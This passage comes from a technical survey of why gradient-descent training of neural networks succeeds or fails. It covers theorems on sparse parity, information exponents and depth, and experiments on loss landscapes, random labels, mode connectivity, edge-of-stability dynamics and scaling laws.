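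Barak and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, when k is even and d is odd. The number of hidden units has to grow roughly like 2^k but doesn't depend on d. Training reaches any chosen error on new inputs in a number of steps polynomial in d. The proof uses special starting weights of +1 and −1, and batches of about d^k examples, large enough that a single step reveals the relevant inputs. Barak and colleagues could not prove the same for the small batches and ordinary starting weights in their experiments.

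They also showed why the error can stay flat while the weights improve. Take a network that outputs the product of three weighted sums, each over its own 100 inputs, only one of which is relevant. All weights start at 1. The slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other two, so with infinitely small steps a relevant weight w grows at the rate w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t) at time t. It has to reach about 10 to stand out against 99 irrelevant weights of 1, which happens at t = 0.9. It reaches 100 at t = 0.99. The error therefore doesn't improve much for about the first nine-tenths of the training time, although the relevant weights grow throughout.

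*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of examples needed to about d^(k−1), the figure suggested by the size of the signal. Its training rule uses only the sign of each slope.

### XOR with ordinary training

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proved a result for k = 2 with much more ordinary training. The network has one hidden ReLU layer, small random starting weights and the logistic loss, and both layers train together on batches of new examples. Training brings the error close to zero with d times a power of log d examples, while lazy training needs about d². The width can range from a power of log d to a polynomial in d.

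The proof follows training through two phases. In the first, the network's output is close to zero, so each hidden unit trains almost as if it were alone. Flipping both relevant inputs of an example leaves its label unchanged. If the unit is on for both versions of the example, their effects on its two relevant weights cancel. If the flip switches the unit on or off, the effects don't cancel, and such switches are more common when the unit already has more weight on the relevant inputs. The relevant weights therefore grow in proportion to their current size, which makes their growth exponential.

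A unit with a positive output weight grows towards one of the two corners with label +1, where the relevant inputs differ, and loses any weight it has in the direction of the corners with label −1. The labels are reversed for a unit with a negative output weight. The starting weights determine which corner a unit grows towards.

At the start, the useful part is about 1/√d of a unit's weight vector. It grows exponentially at a rate of about 0.4 per unit of training time (the number of steps multiplied by η). With d = 10,000 inputs, it has to grow about a hundredfold, which takes about 12 units of time. With a million inputs, it takes about 17.

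In the second phase, a sizeable share of the hidden units already respond mainly to one of the four corners. The incoming and output weights of such a unit speed up each other's growth, so units that haven't picked up the signal grow more slowly by comparison. The logistic loss also gives larger slopes to the corners on which the network is least confident, which evens out learning across the four. Glasgow notes that the argument would fail if the output weights were fixed, because the other units might then grow as fast. The theorem doesn't cover small batches or Gaussian inputs, and Glasgow didn't know how to extend the second phase to Gaussian inputs.

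### Grading difficulty by the information exponent

For parity, the size of the first signal determines how many examples training needs. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, had already found the same relationship for a single unit. In their main example, the target is a single-index function g(u·x), where g is known and the direction u is not. Training uses each example once and rescales the weights to length 1 after every step.

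The overlap between the unit's weights and u measures progress. It starts at about 1/√d and reaches 1 if training succeeds. The average error depends only on this overlap and can be written as a power series in it. The information exponent k is the degree of the first term after the constant. The error's slope at the start of training is then about d^(−(k−1)/2), the same as for a parity of k inputs.

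The table gives examples for Gaussian inputs, where z stands for u·x and the numbers leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent | Example of g(z) | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

The functions z³ and z³ − 3z look similar, but z³ rises with z on average, so training can detect the right direction immediately. Subtracting 3z removes that trend entirely.

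Ben Arous and colleagues proved matching lower bounds, so the grading is nearly exact for this training rule. They also showed that when the exponent is 2 or more, training uses almost all the examples to raise the overlap from its starting value to a clearly positive one. The rest of training takes only about d examples.

### Targets that training learns in stages

A target with several parts can be much easier than its hardest part. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets that depend on three unknown inputs out of d, each +1 or −1:

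- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- x₁x₂x₃

Methods with fixed features need about d³ examples to learn either target. Stochastic gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer, in the mean-field setting, learns the first target from a number of examples proportional to d. It cannot learn the second from any number of examples proportional to d.

The term x₁ has a strong signal, so the hidden units quickly put weight on x₁, and whether a unit is on then depends noticeably on x₁. The slope for the weight on x₂ involves the label times x₂, and for the term x₁x₂ this product is just x₁. The correlation between x₁ and the unit's being on was faint at the start but is now strong, so the units also put weight on x₂. Once they have weight on both x₁ and x₂, they put weight on x₃ in the same way. The target x₁x₂x₃ has no such first step, so training has to find all three inputs at once.

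A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary for learning from about d examples in their setting. It is also sufficient, except for a set of coefficient values that has zero volume.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended the idea to larger steps in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). The leap of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4. They conjectured that ordinary networks need about d^(leap − 1) examples when each training step uses a new example, or about d if the leap is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, x₁x₂x₃x₄ with d = 100 would need about a million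 examples, and adding the term x₁x₂ to the target would reduce this to about a hundred.

In one experiment with d = 100 and 300 hidden units, the target was x₁ plus the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 inputs. The error fell in stages. The network learned x₁ after roughly d steps, the next two terms after about d³ steps each and the last after about d⁴. Between these stages, training stayed near saddle points, where the error hardly changed.

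Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and certain targets, but only with changes to the training rule. They train the hidden layer first, with a cap on the size of its weights, and then train the output layer alone. The second stage is easy because the error surface is convex when the hidden units are fixed. The cap is needed only because the layers train in turn. While the output weights are fixed, some error always remains, so the hidden weights would keep growing after the layer had picked out the right inputs. The experiment trained both layers at once and needed no cap.

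### Using an example twice

The information exponent and the leap measure how hard a task is under a particular training rule. Both assume that each training step uses new examples, and the conjecture also assumes squared error. Reusing examples can make a hard target much easier to learn.

When a step uses an example with label y, it changes the unit's weights by an amount proportional to y. If the next step uses the same example, the unit's total already contains y, so the new slope contains terms such as y². For the target y = z³ − 3z, the label has information exponent 3, but y² has information exponent 2 because it tends to be large when z² is large. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), two consecutive steps on the same batch are enough to learn any single-index polynomial target from about d examples, which recovers a 2024 result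 by Jason Lee and co-authors. Reusing examples doesn't help with parity, where y is always +1 or −1, so y² is always 1.

The generative exponent allows any transformation of the label before measuring the signal. It is at most 2 for all polynomials and for most other targets in common use.

*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to multi-index targets, which depend on several unknown directions instead of one. It proves that a network with one hidden layer can learn most polynomial targets of this kind from about d examples in about d² computing time, both close to the least that any method needs.

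In the proof, the weights start extremely small. Each step then multiplies every unit's weight vector by nearly the same matrix, an average over the training examples. The matrix stretches the vector by a fixed factor along the useful directions and by only about √(d/n) along the others, which is noise from having only n examples. Repeating the step suppresses the noise further. If we ignore constants, T steps need about d^(1 + 1/T) examples. With d = 10,000, one step needs 100 million examples, two steps need a million and four need 100,000.

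Too many steps are also harmful. If the matrix stretches the strongest useful direction twice as much as the weakest at each step, then after 20 steps the weakest is behind by a factor of about a million, and all the units point in almost the same direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the hidden layer at a calculated time, then train the output layer on a second set of examples. The loss also has to suit the target. For a sum of two terms of the form z⁴ − 6z² + 3, for example, the squared error doesn't provide the signal, but a loss that grows less steeply for large errors does.

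*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), by Andrea Montanari and Zihao Wang, covers standard gradient descent without these changes. It gives the exact ratio of n to d at which training begins to find the first difficult direction. But it shows only that the hidden units partly line up with some of the directions, which isn't enough to prove that the trained network predicts well.

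### What depth adds

A second hidden layer helps if the target is built in two steps. In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Zihao Wang, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee studied targets of the form q(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in the d inputs and q is a polynomial of a single number. Their network first learns p from about d^k examples, then learns q from a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. Methods with fixed features treat the whole target as one polynomial. If p has degree 2 and q has degree 3, that polynomial has degree 6, so these methods need about d⁶ examples instead of the network's d², or 10¹² instead of 10,000 when d = 100.

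*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) extends this to several quadratic functions of the inputs at once, using about d⁴ examples. This improves on fixed features only when q has degree above 2.

These comparisons don't show that depth is necessary, because a network with one hidden layer can learn features too. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) compares deep networks with shallow ones that also learn features. For a family of hierarchical targets with Gaussian inputs, each layer reduces the number of dimensions the next must handle, so deep networks need far fewer examples than shallow ones.

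Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved the strongest separation. With eight inputs, their target is a weighted sum of three groups of terms:

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- the product of all eight inputs

For larger d, the products keep doubling in length until they include every input. A network with any fixed number of layers cannot closely approximate this target for large d if its width is polynomial in d, its units are smooth and its weights are not too large. This is because such a network behaves almost like a low-degree polynomial, while at least a third of the target's squared size comes from terms with √d or more factors.

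A network whose depth grows like log d can learn the target in polynomial time. Each layer multiplies pairs of the features found so far, gives each product a weight by fitting the labels, and drops products whose weights are close to zero. A product that has already appeared in another form gets no weight, because it adds nothing to the fit. For d = 1,024, the network has 11 layers and tests about 2 million products in each. A direct search would have to test all of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ subsets of the inputs.

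Ren and colleagues' method could not learn the parity of all the inputs, although a tree of XOR networks can compute it. The method uses the shorter products in the target to determine which features each layer keeps. Parity has no such terms, so every product in the first layer would get a weight near zero. Their training rule also differs a good deal from backpropagation, because it adjusts one weight at a time and compares each layer's own output with the labels. They list ordinary training of all layers at once as the next problem.

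*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) applies the same principle to targets built from random rules over several levels. Convolutional networks learn these targets one layer at a time if the labels are correlated with the lower-level features. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), Amit Daniely proved that stochastic gradient descent on residual networks learns hierarchies when the training data also include labels for the intermediate levels, the correct values that hidden units normally lack. He describes the case with only ordinary labels as open.

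### Attention layers

Theorems about transformers are more recent and cover narrower tasks. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer, trained on targets produced by another network with a similar structure, recovers both the attention scores, which decide how much each position in the input counts, and the weights applied to the content of those positions. It also gives a matching lower bound, so the speed of convergence cannot be improved in this setting.

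*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that transformers can learn to apply a function repeatedly if training moves from easy examples to hard ones. Training takes a single gradient step on each attention layer. The easy examples play the same role as the short products in a staircase. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) covers tasks in which the network writes out intermediate steps, and its proof describes how features emerge, grow and settle.

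*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) finds that a transformer's attention can lag behind its output layer during training when the inputs are unbounded.

### How far the theorems are from practice

Most of these proofs analyze training procedures that differ from ordinary training in several ways. Recent work has removed some of these differences, usually one at a time and for a particular target function.

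- The inputs are Gaussian or uniformly random. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) allows inputs that fall into correlated groups, but still trains the layers in turn and gives the hidden layer only one step. No theorem here covers inputs like photographs or text.
- The layers train one after another. Glasgow removed this for XOR. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) removed it for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, but the target is linear, so a single unit without a hidden layer could learn it. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model: An MSE Analysis of Online SGD Dynamics* (2026) analyses a two-level target with both layers changing together under the squared error.
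- Every step uses new examples. Zhang and colleagues reuse one set while training the hidden layer, and *When Both Layers Learn* uses the same finite set throughout.
- The steps themselves are altered, through caps on the weights, updates that use only signs, very large batches or a calculated stopping time. Glasgow needs only the large batches, and Montanari and Wang use standard gradient descent but prove less about the result.
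- The theorist knows the form of the target and chooses the units, the loss and the learning rate to suit it. No result has removed this. The hardness proofs imply that some restriction on the target has to remain, but they don't determine how broad the family can be.

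## Measurements of large networks in training

People train networks on photographs and text, where none of these theorems applies, and the training usually works. In 1985, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams claimed that error propagation almost always finds a solution, but their only evidence came from tiny tasks. Later researchers tracked the error and its slopes and curvature in networks with up to hundreds of millions of weights.

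### The straight line from start to solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, looked for barriers that training might have to get past. They trained a network as usual, then computed the error at many points on the straight line between its starting weights and its final weights.

They did this for seven models, including networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network for text. In most cases the error was flat at first, then fell smoothly to the end of the line. For one MNIST network they checked 200 points along the whole line, 200 more in its first hundredth and 200 in its last, and found no small bumps. There were two exceptions. The CIFAR-10 network had a low barrier near the start, perhaps because its starting weights were too large. In a model called the MP-DBM, the line ran through a second minimum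 with high error, but the path of training went around it.

The two-weight network with error (1 − ab)² behaves the same way, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. On the line from a = b = 0.1 to a = b = 1, the error falls from 0.98 to 0 without rising, slowly at first because the line starts near the saddle. Goodfellow and colleagues also found a barrier between two separately trained networks, like the one between the two-weight network's solutions.

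A smooth slope along this line is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can draw the line until training has succeeded, and gradient descent has to find the direction without it. The models also already performed very well, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that extensive tuning might have selected settings that make training easy.

### Saddles in small networks

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the main obstacle in training large networks is saddle points, not bad local minima. On certain random error surfaces, stationary points with high error almost always have many downhill directions. To see whether networks are similar, they searched for the stationary points of a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.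 The points lay close to a curve on which the share of directions that curved downwards rose with the error. Many other directions had almost no curvature, so the saddles sat on plateaus.

They searched with Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. On the surface 5x² − y², the slopes are 10x and −2y and the curvatures are 10 and −2, so one step from any point lands on the saddle at (0, 0). This is useful for finding saddles but bad for training. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead. On the same surface, x then goes to 0 and y doubles at every step, so training leaves the saddle quickly. In their experiments on deep and recurrent networks, this method trained better than the alternatives.

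Ordinary training does not necessarily come near the stationary points that Newton's method finds. Goodfellow and colleagues also examined the path of training and found no evidence that saddles or local minima slowed it. They blamed other problems, such as noise in the gradient and curvature that differs greatly between directions.

### Why deep networks used to fail

When Plaut and Hinton added hidden layers in 1987, learning became slower. One cause is that the error signal is multiplied by h(1 − h), which is at most ¼, at every logistic unit it passes through. With one unit per layer and weights of 1, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, so the first layers hardly learn. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, and four changes to network design reduce it.

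- ReLU units have a slope of 1 whenever they are on, so the signal passes through them without shrinking.
- Careful initialization keeps signals the same size from layer to layer. If a layer has m ReLU units, random weights with variance 2/m do this on average. With variance 1/m, the average squared signal halves at each layer, and after 50 layers it is about 10¹⁵ times smaller.
- Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, shifts and rescales each unit's total so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch. Two trainable weights can then adjust the result. This makes it less likely that a unit is off for every example, or stuck at the flat end of an S-curve.
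- Shortcuts add a block's input to its output, as in residual networks. The three-weight network with output abc has no slope at a = b = c = 0. With a shortcut around each weight, its output becomes (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c). If the target is 2, the error's slope at the same point is −2 for every weight.

In *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016), Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu cite batch normalization and shortcuts as evidence that plain gradient descent often does not work well enough by itself.

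With these changes, more layers no longer prevent training. For *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues trained ten copies of each of several image networks from different random starts. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8, 20, 32 and 56 layers ended with average training losses of 0.20, 0.016, 0.0057 and 0.0022, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. The results varied by less than 10% between runs. This is much better evidence of reliability than the 1985 report offered, but other researchers had already refined these designs and settings on the same images.

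### Provoking failure

Świrszcz and colleagues looked for the smallest data set that could trap a network with two inputs, two logistic hidden units and one logistic output, and found this surprisingly difficult. In all their early attempts, training could still escape. They eventually chose a promising arrangement of points and weights, then applied gradient descent to the data instead of the weights, moving the points until the slope of the error was zero for every weight.

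The result uses ten points arranged in a figure of eight. At the bad minimum, the network classifies 40% of them correctly with a loss of 0.578, while with other weights it classifies 80% correctly with a loss of 0.382. They conjectured that this network could not get stuck at a bad minimum with nine points.

They also measured how often training succeeds from random starting weights on ordinary XOR and on a "flattened" version with two of the four points closer together. The table shows the success rates for gradient descent that uses all the examples at each step.

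| Hidden units | XOR, ReLU | XOR, logistic | Flattened XOR, ReLU | Flattened XOR, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 90% | 16% | 62% |
| 3 | 47% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| 7 | 89% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Extra units help, as Rumelhart and colleagues found. But ReLU units, the usual choice for deep networks, do worse than logistic units here, and networks with seven of them still fail in about one run in ten. In the failed runs on the flattened task, the network was almost linear near the data points, as if most of the points lay in one region where no unit switches on or off. Switching to Adam, a training rule that adapts the step size for each weight, could make results worse. Adam never solved the flattened task with two or three logistic units, and with seven it succeeded in 58% of runs.

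Świrszcz and colleagues concluded that training probably behaves well only when the data have a suitable structure. An experiment published the same month suggests that the labels do not need such structure, at least for large networks.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones, so there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They trained several standard networks on these images with the same settings they had used for the real labels.

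| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

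On new images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which gets 10% right. Training took only a small factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network got 95.2% of its random training labels right. The only reported failure to converge on random labels was AlexNet with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

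Fitting the training data is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything, and claim 4 can hold while claim 6 fails completely. The same design, trained by the same rule to zero training error, can reach 86% accuracy on new images if the training labels are true and 10% if they are random. The theorems for very wide networks also cover random labels, but at far greater widths. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's formula for ReLU units gives about 200 million hidden units for CIFAR-10, while the last network in the table has 512.

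The experiment also undermined a standard explanation of why networks predict well on new data, that they can represent only fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the resulting puzzle that the method generalizes without a simple class of models. Zhang and colleagues showed that explicit restraints such as weight decay do not solve this puzzle. The small Inception network reached 85.8% accuracy on new images without any of them, and 89.3% at best with them.

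Training on random labels can be useful, however. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes sped up the second, because the network had picked up properties of the images themselves. At other times it harmed the second stage, because the later layers had become too specialized.

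### Paths between separately trained networks

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image networks from different random starts and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. In the middle of the line, the error on CIFAR-10 test images rose to 90% for VGG-16, the same as guessing, and to 80% and 66% for two residual networks. The researchers then let the path have one bend and trained the position of the bend to keep the average error along the path low. The training loss and the test error stayed nearly constant along the bent path.

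Draxler and colleagues independently found the same thing with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of points between two trained networks and moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points could not slide down to the ends. For 56-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the path averaged 0.014, compared with 0.0022 at the ends, and the test error rose from 6.9% to 7.4%. Small networks had higher barriers. In a network with a single convolutional layer of 12 channels, the loss rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

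They explained the effect with XOR. Swapping the two hidden units gives an equally good network, but no continuous path leads from one to the other without an error on the way. A third hidden unit removes the obstacle:

1. The third unit becomes a copy of the second, and the output unit switches from the second to the third.
2. The second unit, now unused, becomes a copy of the first and takes over its job.
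3. The first unit, now unused, becomes a copy of the third and takes over from it.

The first two units have swapped roles, the third is idle again, and the network has given the correct output on all four cases throughout. Venturi and colleagues' proof for wide networks uses redundant units in a similar way, but it needs at least as many hidden units as examples. The networks in these experiments have at most hundreds of units or channels per layer and 50,000 training images, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The measurements don't show whether there are bad minima that training doesn't reach, because both ends of every path were networks that had trained successfully.

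Reordering units also explains much of the barrier on the straight line between two trained networks. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends, a definition that *BUMP* (2026) credits to Jonathan Frankle and colleagues. In 2023 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the hidden units of one network to match those of another, and the barrier almost disappeared. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports a barrier of zero between transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after a more general kind of matching. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that merged networks performed as well as the originals without any reordering once the networks were wide enough. Without matching, extra width or a shared early stage of training, a straight path usually still crosses a high barrier, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*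 (2026) notes.

### Training at the edge of stability

The descent lemma guarantees that the error falls as long as the curvature stays below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured whether real training stays within this limit. They trained on all the examples at each step and tracked the sharpness, which is the greatest curvature in any direction.

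One network with two hidden layers of 200 units was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so the sharpness limit, 2/η, was 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, each swing larger than the last, and about 215 steps later the error jumped. It then came down again and kept falling, with frequent rises, although the usual theory predicted that the weights would diverge. The sharpness meanwhile stayed at or just above 200.

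Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in eleven network designs on this task, in a small transformer trained on text, and when they trained with momentum, which changes the limit. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new limit.

Smaller steps would avoid the instability, but training would need many more of them. For a VGG network on the whole of CIFAR-10, training with nearly infinitely small steps raised the sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay within the limit throughout, η would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16.

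Theorems that guarantee the error falls at every step are still correct, but they describe slower training than people use. Mu and Klabjan's rule for setting the learning rate has this limitation. The gap may be smaller for Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem on very wide networks, because Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less during training in wider networks.

### What keeps training from diverging

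Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a mechanism in 2022. Let x be the weights' position along the sharpest direction, and let the curvature K there depend on another weight y, so that part of the error is ½K(y)x². Each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηK. Once K exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in size at every step. But the slope for y contains ½K′(y)x², which has the same sign whether x is positive or negative, so it always pushes y towards lower curvature, and more strongly as the swings in x grow. When K has fallen below 2/η, the swings shrink, the push fades and the curvature can rise again.

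*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved for one simple function that training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) predicts the course of training numerically, using a continuous equation in place of the training steps, and reproduces both the jumps in the error and the swings in the sharpness. *The Road Taken* (2026) compared several training rules, including Adam, and found that each settles at a consistent distance from the limit given by the simple formula, so the formula needs a correction for each rule.

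According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the push towards lower curvature affects groups of training examples differently, depending on whether reducing their error also reduces the sharpness.

Theorists have proved that the sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in ordinary ones.

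### Language models

Most large networks train on batches, and Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness doesn't settle at any predictable value in that case. Cai, Huang and colleagues developed a test that works for batches and for Adam-like update rules (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026). They applied it to over 3,000 saved states from more than 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights.

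At each saved state, they replaced the true error surface with a quadratic surface that has the same slope and curvature at that point, then simulated training on it with a range of learning rates. Training is at the edge of stability if the simulation stays stable at the actual learning rate but diverges at a slightly higher one. In one run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

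Most runs were at the edge for much of training. They usually left it when the learning rate dropped near the end, as it does in standard schedules, and could stay away after a large enough drop. Runs with small batches were rarely at the edge. The smallest model was often at the edge with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, but mostly not with 256.

In every run, the surface also curved downwards in some directions. After the early phase of training, this downward curvature was less than a tenth of the largest upward curvature. The weights were therefore never in a convex region, but training still made steady progress.

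The learning rate can still be too high. With a peak rate of 0.04, about ten times what the simulation could tolerate, the models finished training but ended with a higher error than those trained at lower rates. Cai and colleagues did not explain why training at the edge is harmless but training far beyond it is not.

The final error of a language model is surprisingly predictable. For a given type of network, the error on new text follows a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation. If the exponent for data were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such predictability strongly suggests a simple explanation, although nobody has found it or can reliably calculate the exponents in advance. These scaling laws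 also partly answer the 1988 objection that success on toy problems would not carry over to larger ones, since on text, at least, error has fallen regularly as networks and data have grown.

### Guarantees or measured laws

Simon and colleagues want theorists to stop concentrating on worst cases. They propose a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, in which theorists would predict average quantities, such as the final error or the sharpness, and test the predictions by experiment. They argue that experiments on networks are unusually easy because every weight and slope can be measured, and that physicists often found laws by measurement long before they could derive them.

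They also answer sceptics who say that decades of work have produced no theory, arguing that large networks worth measuring are recent. When others object that language models are too complicated for a theory, they reply that partial theories are already useful, for instance for transferring training settings from small models to large ones.

They expect their theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted" cases. These cases include XOR, the two-bit adder, on which training failed half the time in 1985, and the ten-point dataset of Świrszcz and colleagues. Excluding them is sensible for a theory of image and language models, but it leaves out the tasks on which people first asked whether training is reliable.

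A more serious limitation of measured laws is that almost all the measurements come from tasks and network designs that researchers kept because training worked on them, usually after much tuning. The measurements are good evidence of how often training succeeds on such tasks, but they cannot show which new tasks it will fail on. Nobody could have predicted from the scaling laws for text that training would fail on an unknown parity of about 30 inputs. The statistical-query bound explains that failure and identifies other tasks with the same problem. But no worst-case theorem gave reason to expect that a network would learn to recognise photographs or continue a text.

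Simon and colleagues propose a test that could narrow the gap between the two approaches. A good theory should calculate the exponents of a scaling law from the data, the network and the training rule before anyone runs the experiment. Such a theory might also predict when a task has no useful scaling law.
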